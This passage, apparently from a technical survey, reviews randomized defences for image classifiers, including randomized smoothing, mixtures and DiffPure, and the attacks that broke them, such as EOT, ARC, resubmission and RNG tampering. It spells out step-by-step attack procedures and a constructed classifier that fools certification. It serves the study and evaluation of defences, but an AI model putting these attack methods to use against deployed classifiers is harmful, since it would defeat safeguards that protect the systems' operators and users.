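The logarithm comes from a union bound. If each permitted input has an error probability below $1/2 - \gamma$, the probability that most of the $t$ draws get a given one wrong is at most $e^{-2\gamma^2 t}$. The probability that this happens for at least one permitted input is therefore at most $|A(x)|e^{-2\gamma^2 t}$, and increasing $t$ by an amount proportional to $\log|A(x)|$ cancels the factor $|A(x)|$.

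The bound can be well above the original risk. If the randomized classifier's adversarial risk is $a$, then $s(\gamma)$ is at most $2a/(1-2\gamma)$. With $a = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the stored vote's risk could be as high as 13.5%. For the even classifier described earlier, whose best attack succeeds 10% of the time on every input, $s(\gamma)$ is 0 and the bound is only $\beta$.

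Even with logarithmic growth, the number of stored draws needed for images is enormous. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps either way has as many as $17^{3072}$ images to choose from, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the theorem requires about 87 million stored draws. The constant of 100 is larger than necessary, and a tighter version of the same argument needs about 440,000 draws, but running a network that many times for each image is still impractical.

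*Distributional Adversarial Loss* tests this on an existing defence that puts random filters in the first layer of an image network. The fixed version takes the majority vote of only 11 networks, each trained with its own stored filters. It is compared with a single network that draws fresh filters 30 times per image. Both were attacked with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps to increase the loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 63.02% with stored filters and 62.49% with fresh ones, a difference about the size of the sampling error for 10,000 images.

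The experiment provides little evidence about the theorem, which fixes the random choices of an already trained classifier and doesn't cover training a separate network for each choice. Both versions also scored higher under AutoAttack (66.96% and 65.91%) than under projected gradient descent, which suggests that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is normally stronger, wasn't working properly here.

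### Rounded arithmetic and weak random numbers

The proof for randomized smoothing assumes exact Gaussian noise, independent draws, and a classifier $f$ that doesn't remember earlier calls. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that a classifier which outputs one label for its first million calls and another afterwards would receive false certificates.

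Rounding can also make a certified radius wrong. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits can carry traces of the original value. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that uses these traces to tell which image the noise was added to. The proof depends on overlap between the noisy copies of two neighbouring images, but after rounding they hardly overlap. In one example, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point that had an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.8. Voráček and Hein also built a classifier that sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes and gets a certified radius of 3 on every image, even though each one has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

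Ordinary networks don't seem to exploit rounding. Voráček and Hein replaced the standard procedure with a sound one that draws the noisy pixel values directly as whole numbers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share of images certified at each radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. When all images shared one stored set of noise, the sound version took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82. Sharing the noise keeps each certificate's failure probability below $\alpha$, but one unlucky set can make many certificates wrong at once. Since the fix adds so little time, there is little reason to omit it, especially if a regulator relies on certificates from a company that could build a classifier to cheat.

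Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the random number generator, which is possible when the user runs the certification on someone else's machine. Small changes to the generator distorted the noise and inflated the certified radii, while accuracy stayed close to normal. In their strongest setting, the reported radius was more than 1.5 times the original for 28% of the CIFAR-10 images they compared, and the largest increase was 81-fold. NIST's standard tests for random number generators, run with default settings, did not detect the attacks. The smoothed classifier can be as robust as before, but a user who trusts an inflated radius will wrongly rule out attacks that succeed.

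## Experiments with attacks that average over the draws

Most randomized defences have no proof like the one behind randomized smoothing, so their designers test them with attacks and report the accuracy that remains. Some of these tests were flawed because the attack used too few draws, and others because it averaged over the draws correctly but optimized the wrong quantity.

### Attacks fitted to one draw

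A standard white-box attack such as projected gradient descent changes an image to raise the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the scores favour a wrong label. It repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the loss and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Against a randomized classifier, an attacker can fix one draw $r$ and run this attack on $C(\cdot\,;r)$. The resulting image may fool that draw every time, but the system will classify it using another draw, with a different decision boundary.

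Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, work out when such an attack fails. Suppose the classifier's score $f_c$ for each label $c$ changes linearly with the image. Let $\delta$ be a perturbation that the attacker fitted to some earlier draws, and let the scores come from the new draws that will classify the image. If the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly, the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong label $c$,

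$$\|\nabla (f_y - f_c)\|_2 \; \|\delta\|_2 \, \cos\alpha_c \;<\; f_y(x) - f_c(x).$$

The right side is the correct label's lead over $c$, and the left side is how much of that lead the perturbation removes. $\alpha_c$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the direction that shrinks the lead fastest. With a deterministic classifier, the attacker can compute that direction and make the angle zero. Each new draw changes that direction, and if the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the perturbation increases the lead.

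The condition works well for small changes, even though real networks aren't linear. In a test on 100 images of clothing, the share that satisfied it was close to the measured accuracy under weak attacks.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy is to fit the perturbation to many draws at once. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this method, expectation over transformation (EOT), because altered images often stopped fooling a classifier when a camera viewed them from a new angle. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used it against defences whose randomness comes from the classifier. Their white-box attacker has to act before the draw, so the right measure of success is $V_{\text{before}}$.

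For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack can run as follows:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$, or with a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Make $k$ fresh draws $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from the defence's distribution.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$ for each draw, and average the $k$ gradients.
4. Change each pixel value by a small step $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of the average.
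5. Cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.
6. Return to step 2 with new draws. After the last round, test the image on draws that the attack never used.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(x+\delta,\, y;\, r_i)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for step 5. Averaging is legitimate because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

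$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L].$$

The attacker wants a high error probability $p(x')$, but a gradient attack can't maximize it directly when a mixture has only a few models. A tiny change to the image almost never changes any model's prediction, so the gradient of $p$ is zero nearly everywhere. The attack instead maximizes the average loss, which varies smoothly. A high average loss usually goes with a high error probability, but not always.

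### Defences that EOT overturned

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or random. The team's new attacks broke six of those seven defences completely and the other partially. Three of the six completely broken defences used randomness.

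Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then padding it at random to 331. Their strongest attack optimized the image against a small fixed set of these patterns, and accuracy fell only to 32.8% on images that the undefended classifier had got right. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. But there are only 12,528 combinations of width and position, and EOT doesn't need to try them all because it samples new ones at every step. Using EOT with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output their chosen label for every image. They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns.

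Guo and colleagues had tested random cropping alongside two other transformations. One drops random pixels and fills in the gaps, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Their strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy under attack. They credited this largely to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues attacked the two other transformations by combining EOT with BPDA, which replaces steps that have no useful gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

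Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off some of the network's neurons on each run. They tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step, computed from a single draw. A later attack took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

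Athalye and colleagues also repeated two of these tests with a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier erred on all ten runs. The attack on random resizing still succeeded on every image, and accuracy with pruning stayed below 10%. An image with an error probability of 0.74 would meet this standard only 5% of the time, so most of the altered images must have fooled the classifier on nearly every draw, exploiting a weakness that the draws shared and the randomness had hidden.

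Averaging over ten draws takes ten times as many gradient computations as using one. Athalye and colleagues don't count this extra computation as robustness, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence stronger. Sharad and colleagues take a less strict view of their own iteration counts.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes, from a defence for speech recognition, that adding randomness to a defence rarely helps when there is no principled reason to include it.

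### How many draws the attacker needs

The right number of draws per step depends on how much the gradients vary. Suppose the gradient from one draw is the average gradient $\mu$ plus a random part ten times as long as $\mu$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the random part is usually roughly perpendicular to $\mu$. Averaging over $k$ draws divides the length of the random part by $\sqrt{k}$. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and $\mu$.

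| Draws averaged | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

If the scores are linear, this cosine is also the average damage that a step of fixed length does on fresh draws, as a fraction of the most that any step of that length could do. So ten draws could be plenty for one defence and far too few for another.

Däubener and Fischer tested the effect on six networks. Four classify FashionMNIST images of clothing, two using random weights and two adding Gaussian noise to the image. The other two classify CIFAR-10 images and use dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons on every run. The attack took one gradient step under $\ell_2$, using 1, 5, 10, 100 or, in some tests, 1,000 draws. Each network then averaged its scores over 100 new draws.

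More attack draws lowered accuracy for every network, but the effect levelled off at different numbers of draws. For the network with the weaker input noise, going from 1 draw to 5 or more changed accuracy very little. For one of the networks with random weights, accuracy kept falling until about 100 draws. The same trend appeared in a 100-step projected gradient attack, although Däubener and Fischer point out that this attack needs fewer draws per step because it makes new ones at each step. With one draw per step, it uses 100 draws in total, so $k$ alone doesn't measure how thoroughly an attack has sampled.

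They also argue that more attack draws can never fully cancel the benefit of randomness, because the angle $\alpha_c$ stays above zero however well the attacker knows $\mu$. The angle does stay above zero, but this argument may overstate the protection. In the linear case, a perturbation along $\mu$ lowers the correct label's average lead by the full $\|\mu\|\|\delta\|$, the same amount as against a deterministic classifier with those average scores. The remaining angle only makes the result vary between runs, so some may still be correct, but others will be wrong by a wider margin.

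The number of draws that the classifier itself averages over mattered much less. The table shows accuracy in per cent on unaltered and attacked images, with 100 attack draws.

| Network | Unaltered, 1 draw | Unaltered, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.03 | 85.21 | 35.76 | 36.50 |
| Infinite mixture | 79.15 | 85.72 | 44.67 | 47.96 |
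| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 86.98 | 88.63 | 36.15 | 35.91 |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.76 | 88.27 | 40.63 | 39.67 |
| Dropout 0.3 | 92.08 | 92.74 | 42.64 | 42.82 |
| Dropout 0.6 | 92.68 | 93.69 | 47.18 | 47.02 |

This is because averaging over more draws brings the network's gradient closer to $\mu$ in direction but also makes it shorter, and the two effects cancel in the condition above. An exception is the infinite mixture, a network with random weights and a different training objective from the Bayesian one. It gained 3.3 points under attack and 6.6 on unaltered images. In most of these networks, a single run and an average of 100 also probably agree on nearly every image. The Bayesian network's probability for the correct label had a standard deviation of only 0.019 between draws, compared with 0.047 for the infinite mixture.

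Within each pair of similar networks, the more random one kept more accuracy under attack. A single gradient step is a weak test, so it's unclear how much of that advantage would remain under a stronger attack.

*Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a randomized defence, reports that attackers in the literature typically use about 10 to 30 draws. It argues that a fair evaluation should target the exact average of the classifier's scores, and that nobody should declare an attack successful without enough draws to approximate that average. This rule is reasonable only for a system that averages over many runs.

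### When the average gradient points between two boundaries

When a randomized classifier is a mixture of a few models, an attacker can avoid sampling error by running every model and weighting the results by their exact probabilities. Even so, the best-known experiment on mixtures produced a wrong result.

Pinot and colleagues built their mixture in 2020 from two networks. They trained the first on adversarial examples and the second in the normal way on images altered to fool the first. The mixture uses the second network with probability 0.2. Under an averaged projected gradient attack, the mixture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 0.40 and 0.26.

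Even if we accept the attack's results, mixing produced just part of the reported gain. According to the supplement, the first network in the 0.55 mixture scored 0.46 alone, so mixing added only 0.09. The rest came from comparing the mixture with a different adversarially trained network, chosen for its accuracy on unaltered images.

The members' own risks already limited the accuracy to at most 0.50. With these weights the limit falls to about 0.48, because an attacker who can always fool the second network can reduce accuracy to 0.2 on the 54% of images where the first is vulnerable, and to 0.8 on the rest.

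Pinot and colleagues tested their attack carefully, but none of their checks could reveal that it was maximizing the wrong quantity. They restarted the attack three times from random points and found that doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200 changed nothing. The loss had settled by the end of the search, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, which they took as proof that the gradients were sound.

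Dbouk and Shanbhag explained the failure in 2022 with two linear classifiers. The gradient of the mixture's expected loss is a weighted sum of the two classifiers' gradients, so an averaged attack behaves like an ordinary attack on a third linear classifier that may not be in the mixture. In their example, the attacker could cross either boundary by moving straight towards it, but the averaged gradient points between those two directions, and the perturbation reaches the budget limit before it crosses either boundary.

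For example, suppose the two classifiers are equally likely to be drawn, and their margins (the score for the correct label, negative when the classifier errs) are $1 - \delta_1$ and $1 - \delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to two pixels. The $\ell_2$ budget is 1.2. The table uses the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$.

| Perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ | Margin of the first | Margin of the second | Average loss | Error probability |
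|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | −0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1.2) | 1 | −0.2 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0 |

The third perturbation has the highest average loss of any within the budget, but it fools neither classifier. A perfect search would still return it, so more steps or restarts can't help. Pinot and colleagues' projected gradient attack averages the networks' raw scores instead of the loss, but this makes no difference here because the average margin is also lowest at the third perturbation.

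If two boundaries lie on opposite sides of the image, the gradients can cancel completely, so that the attack stops moving. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that some methods for training diverse ensembles deliberately push the models' gradients apart. This can raise a mixture's measured robustness just by weakening the averaged attack.

### An attack designed for mixtures

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, called ARC, considers the models one at a time. For linear classifiers it works as follows:

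1. Sort the models from most to least probable, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next model, find the nearest decision boundary and the direction that leads to it.
3. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool this model if its boundary is within the budget, then rescale the result to the full budget.
4. Keep the new perturbation if the mixture's expected accuracy has not gone up. Otherwise return to the old one.
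5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining models.

Step 4 is the key step because it compares error probabilities instead of losses. In the example, ARC first tries (1.2, 0), which fools the first classifier and gives an error probability of 0.5. The next candidate fools the second classifier but not the first, so the error probability stays at 0.5, the highest possible at this budget. For neural networks, ARC treats each network as linear near the current image, takes a small step, and repeats the whole procedure many times.

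Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC, unlike the averaged attack, is consistent for linear classifiers. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but the experiments on them are convincing. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained two-network mixtures with Pinot and colleagues' method and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network design | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
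|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

Every mixture beat the single network by 8 to 16 points under the averaged attack but did worse than it by 3 to 6 points under ARC. The same reversal occurred under $\ell_2$ and on three other datasets. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the single network scored 24.33%, while the mixture scored 35.92% under the averaged attack and 19.54% under ARC.

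Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixing probabilities, using ARC throughout, and found that the mixture did best when the first network's probability was 1, which means using that network alone. This answers the objection that the mixtures did worse only because they faced ARC, which might be a stronger attack than the projected gradient descent used on the single networks. The probability had originally been set to about 0.9 because that value looked best under the averaged attack, so the faulty attack had also led to a poor choice of defence.

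A more extensive search made the averaged attack slightly less effective. For the ResNet-20 mixture, robust accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random starting point, and to 62.95% with ten random restarts. The restarts keep whichever perturbation has the highest expected loss, and the two-classifier example shows why that can be the wrong choice.

Another test used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each resisted about 87% of the images designed to fool another, but attacks aimed at a network itself fooled it every time. An even mixture of the three had 43.36% accuracy under the averaged attack and 14.88% under ARC. The second figure means that an average of about 0.45 of the three networks labeled each image correctly, so ARC usually found a single image that fooled at least two of them. Low transfer of attacks between models is therefore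 poor evidence that they have no adversarial examples in common.

ARC can also miss the best attack. In the earlier three-model mixture, suppose ARC starts with $u$, which fools A and leaves an expected accuracy of 0.6. If its next candidate fools only B and the one after that fools only C, each would raise the expected accuracy to 0.7. ARC therefore rejects both and never reaches $v$, which fools both B and C and would lower the expected accuracy to 0.4.

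The same caution applies to new randomized image defences. The averaged attack in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* avoids the simplest mistake, but an attack designed for the specific defence could still lower its robust accuracy.

### Attackers who see only noisy outputs

Black-box attackers have no gradients to average, so they must learn from the system's outputs. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes two kinds of add-on defence against attackers who use the model's scores. Preprocessing changes the input before the model runs, usually at random, so the attacker observes the loss on a transformed image instead of the one submitted. This can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Postprocessing changes the scores the attacker receives but keeps the predicted label, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also doesn't protect against an attacker who uses only the labels.

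A score-based attacker changes the image slightly and checks whether the loss rises. Random preprocessing adds noise to this check. If the true change in loss is 0.01 but each reading varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker learns almost nothing from a single comparison. Averaging 200 readings of each image reduces the noise in their difference to 0.01, but that is still about the size of the change itself, so a reliable answer takes several times more readings.

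A label-only attacker often starts with two images, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, and searches between them for the boundary. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the remaining distance. One query per step is enough with a deterministic classifier, but a randomized classifier can give a misleading answer and send the search into the wrong half. The attacker can repeat the query and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, the following numbers of queries are enough for the majority to be right with probability 99%.

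| Error probability at the midpoint | Queries |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 231 |
| 0.51 or 0.49 | about 23,000 |

An attack needs a very large number of queries close to the point where the error probability is 0.5. But the attacker has little reason to locate that point exactly, since the goal is an image that fools the classifier as often as possible. Stopping where the error probability is clearly above 0.5 takes far fewer queries and gives a better attack. Randomness can therefore protect a service that charges for queries or blocks users who send too many, but it offers much less protection to a service that does neither.

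## Experiments with fixed seeds and repeated submission

An attacker who can send images freely to a randomized classifier can keep resubmitting the same image instead of improving it, because each submission gets a new random draw. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski, Tramèr, Bauer and Carlini measured how much this helps the attacker. They also tested whether removing the randomness from three randomized defences weakens them.

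They call the attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker sees only the label each time and doesn't optimize between submissions, so several people submitting the same image would do just as well.

### Sending one image many times

Let $c$ be the probability that the classifier labels a given image correctly on one run. If each submission uses a fresh draw, the classifier labels the image correctly on all $N$ submissions with probability $c^N$. If $c$ is 0.95, that probability is about 60% for ten submissions and 8% for fifty.

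Lucas and colleagues compare this with the deterministic analogue, the same defence with its random seed fixed. Let $q_d$ be 1 if the classifier with seed $d$ labels the image correctly and 0 otherwise. Sending the image again doesn't change the label. They state that $c^N \le q_d$ for every input, and conclude that a randomized classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than a deterministic one.

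The inequality fails for any input on which the fixed seed happens to err. Then $q_d$ is 0, while $c^N$ is still positive unless the classifier never gets the image right. With $c = 0.95$, one seed in twenty mislabels the image permanently, so the attacker succeeds on the first submission. The randomized version would still have had a 60% chance of surviving ten. The correct statement averages over seeds:

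$$c^N \;\le\; c \;=\; \mathbb{E}_d[q_d].$$

This holds for each input, and so on average over a test set. A defender who picks a seed at random and keeps it does at least as well in expectation against this attacker, but may pick a seed that does worse than average.

The size of that risk depends on whether a bad seed is bad for many images. When the seed only sets the noise, a seed that causes an error on one image is probably fine for most others, and accuracy over a large test set should hardly change. In a mixture, the seed picks a whole model. If the mixture uses a robust model 90% of the time and a vulnerable one 10% of the time, one fixed seed in ten makes the operator use the vulnerable model for every query. An image that fools only that model then works every time, whereas with fresh draws it would have a 59% chance of failing five times in a row.

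The inequality also takes the image as given. An attacker who knows the fixed seed can build an image for that seed, but can't do so for random draws that haven't been made yet.

### The smoothing experiment

For their main test of resubmission, Lucas and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a majority vote over noisy copies. A network trained on noisy images labeled 100,000 noisy copies of each of their CIFAR-10 test images. They shuffled these labels, divided them into groups of $n$, and treated the most common label in each group as one output of the smoothed classifier. With $n = 100$, this gives 1,000 outputs per image, and the share of correct outputs estimates $c$. The deterministic analogue reuses the same $n$ noise patterns every time, so it needs only one output per image.

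At every $n$ tested, even $n = 100$, the randomized version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's as the number of submissions grew. The fixed version's accuracy stayed flat.

A vote protects images with a clear majority almost completely, so the losses must come mostly from images near a tie. Suppose there are two labels and each vote uses 101 noisy copies. If each copy has a 30% chance of getting the wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong vote in a hundred submissions is below 1%. If each copy has a 40% chance, a single vote is wrong about 2% of the time, and the chance of at least one wrong vote rises to 18% over ten submissions and 87% over a hundred.

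This experiment used unattacked images, so the decline comes entirely from ordinary errors. An attacker who first altered an image to bring it closer to a tie would gain more from resubmitting it. However, Lucas and colleagues always took the leading label, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains on near-ties and contradicts the ideal smoothed classifier on at most 0.1% of runs. For an image that the ideal classifier gets right, a hundred submissions would therefore produce at least one wrong label with probability below 10%, though they might produce many abstentions.

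### White-box attacks on the fixed versions

A defence might still need its randomness against an attacker who computes gradients rather than just resubmitting inputs. Lucas and colleagues therefore ran projected gradient descent against the random and fixed versions of each defence, using the original papers' code.

For randomized smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining the labels of several nearby points, whether or not the attacker can predict those points.

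The drawback of fixing the seed here is that the smoothing certificate doesn't cover an attacker who knows the noise patterns in use. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this and find it curious that their attack did no better with the seed than without it. That result doesn't restore the guarantee, because it concerns only one attack and the guarantee covered all of them.

The second defence uses an energy-based model, a network that classifies images and also scores how typical they are of its training data. The defence adds noise to an image, changes it in small steps to make it more typical, and then classifies the result. Lucas and colleagues ran this process on one, two or five copies of each image in parallel and measured robust accuracy at four perturbation sizes. The random and fixed versions had nearly identical robust accuracy.

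A fixed seed also lets an evaluator check a gradient attack by brute force. Lucas and colleagues pick a one- to six-dimensional slice of the input space, lay a grid over the part within the budget, and classify every grid point. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses in the same slice, the gradients are probably misleading. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each search found, counting an image as vulnerable if any search succeeded on it.

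| Search | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Random points | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Gradient attack, 1 start | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Gradient attack, 20 starts | 1.00 | 0.91 |

In six dimensions, a grid with nine points per axis can have up to 531,441 points. Testing them all is feasible when each point needs one run, but with a randomized classifier, each point would need enough runs to estimate an error probability.

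### DiffPure with one, two and three seeds

The third defence, DiffPure, is where the random and fixed versions differed most. Nie and colleagues proposed this form of diffusion-based purification in 2022. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, then denoises the result before it goes to the classifier. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small changes so that the diffusion model rebuilds a clean image. Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that as they added more noise, accuracy on unaltered images kept falling, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

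Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack's version of projected gradient descent. They tested one fixed noise pattern, several patterns used in turn, and fresh noise. They don't state the perturbation budget or how many draws the attack averaged at each step. The last column of the table is calculated from their first result and is not in their paper.

| Noise patterns | Measured robust accuracy | Highest value consistent with 67% per pattern |
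|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2, in turn | 83% | 83.5% |
| 3, in turn | 88% | 89% |
| Fresh every time | 88% | – |

The limit exists because an attacker can always aim at one pattern and ignore the others. If the attack works on 33% of images when that pattern comes up, and the pattern comes up half the time, the attacker succeeds at least 16.5% of the time.

The measured values are within a point of the limit, as if no altered image ever fooled two patterns. The attack was even weaker than this suggests, because the limit ignores ordinary mistakes. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images at about 90%. If that holds here, an attack aimed at only one of two patterns would leave an accuracy of about 67% on that pattern and at most about 90% on the other, for an average of at most about 78.5%. The attack on the two-pattern version left accuracy higher than this, so it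 would have done better by targeting only one pattern. The 88% accuracy with fresh noise is close to DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images.

Lucas and colleagues observe that 67% is 76% of 88%, and infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from its deterministic denoising. In doing so, they credit the denoiser for every image that a weak attack failed to fool. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random part, but the denoising steps add noise too, as the equations in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) show. If the fixed seed covered only the initial noise, the 67% version was still partly random.

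### Later attacks on DiffPure

The 21-point gap between one seed and fresh noise could come from real protection or from a weak attack. Better attacks developed later against DiffPure suggest that the weak attack explains most of the gap.

To compute the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the loss, an attacker has to trace the calculation back through every denoising step, and there are often a hundred. Storing all the steps takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, a shortcut that recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 using this method. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists that figure among results that later tests found to be too high.

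Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a shorter denoising process with few enough steps to backpropagate through directly. With both methods, they took 200 gradient steps and averaged 20 draws per step. At the standard budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. Since the number of draws was the same, the 27.5-point drop came from better gradients for each draw. AutoAttack was weaker than plain projected gradient descent, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60%. Liu and colleagues also distrust AutoAttack here, because Nie and colleagues had found cases in which its version for randomized models was weaker than its standard version.

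Du, Hill and Cai (May 2026) used exact gradients in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their program saves the image after each denoising step and recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. This keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of steps, but takes about twice as long. With 20 draws per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.69%, so Lee and Kim's surrogate had already come close to the exact-gradient result.

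Du and colleagues also reran the old adjoint attack and tested its images on fresh noise. Robust accuracy was 88.33%, compared with 93.33% on unaltered images. The sample was small (100 images according to the paper, though 88.33% fits a sample of 60 better), but the result is close to the 88% that Lucas and colleagues measured.

Averaging good gradients can still go wrong when the draws have different weaknesses. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, argue that this often happens with DiffPure. The gradients from different draws then pull in different directions and partly cancel, as they do for some mixtures. Their attack handles each step as follows:

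1. Purify the current image ten times and record the loss for each draw.
2. Estimate how likely each draw is to belong to the largest group that one perturbation could fool.
3. Weight the draws' gradients by these estimates, so that the attack concentrates on that group and gives up on the rest.
4. To save time, trace the weighted gradient back through only one representative purification.

This cut robust accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for ordinary averaging with the same number of draws. Tracing all ten purifications lowered it by another 3.5 points, while doubling the draws to 20 lowered it by only 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues used a larger classifier than the one in Lee and Kim's 46.84% result. For the larger one, Lee and Kim had measured 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% under its own attack.

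Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 draws per step and fixed several bugs in earlier attacks, such as rounding that made the time steps differ between the forward and backward calculations. They also explain why good gradients work so well against purification. DiffPure relies on the denoiser to turn any input into a natural image, but the denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attack that traces gradients through it can make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

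The table compares these tests. "One submission" includes averages over several independent runs, because these averages estimate the success rate of a single attempt.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Draws per gradient step | Submissions | Single answer or vote | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, fresh noise | not stated | 1 | single | 88% |
| Lee and Kim, adjoint gradients | 20 | 1 | single | 74.38% |
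| Lee and Kim, surrogate gradients | 20 | 1 | single | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary averaging | 10 | 1 | single | 52.73% |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary averaging | 10 | 10 | single | 31.05% |
| Wang and colleagues, selective attack | 10 | 1 | single | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues, selective attack | 10 | 10 | single | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | up to 128 | several | single | below 17.19% |
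| Du and colleagues | 20 | 1 | single | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | 20 | 1 | average of 50 runs | 42.75% |

With fresh noise and one submission, the better attacks reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 42% to 47%. Lucas and colleagues measured 67% with a single seed, which should have been easier to attack. If they used the standard budget, both of their figures were far too high, and the gap between them is weak evidence of how much randomness contributes. Too little averaging may well explain the pattern across one, two and three seeds, but poor gradients seem to have distorted the results at least as much.

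A similar correction applies to *Stochastic Security*, whose defence purifies images with an energy-based model over 1,500 random steps and averages the result over many runs. The paper reported a robust accuracy of 54.90%. Du and colleagues used exact gradients to reduce this to 6.08% on a version with slightly smoothed activation functions. Hill co-wrote both papers.

### Retries, lucky failures and votes

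In tests by Wang and colleagues, submitting each image ten times roughly halved DiffPure's robust accuracy, but the attack did not cause all of that loss. DiffPure classified 90.98% of unaltered images correctly on a single run but only 76.56% correctly on all ten runs, so nearly a quarter of them produced at least one error without any attack.

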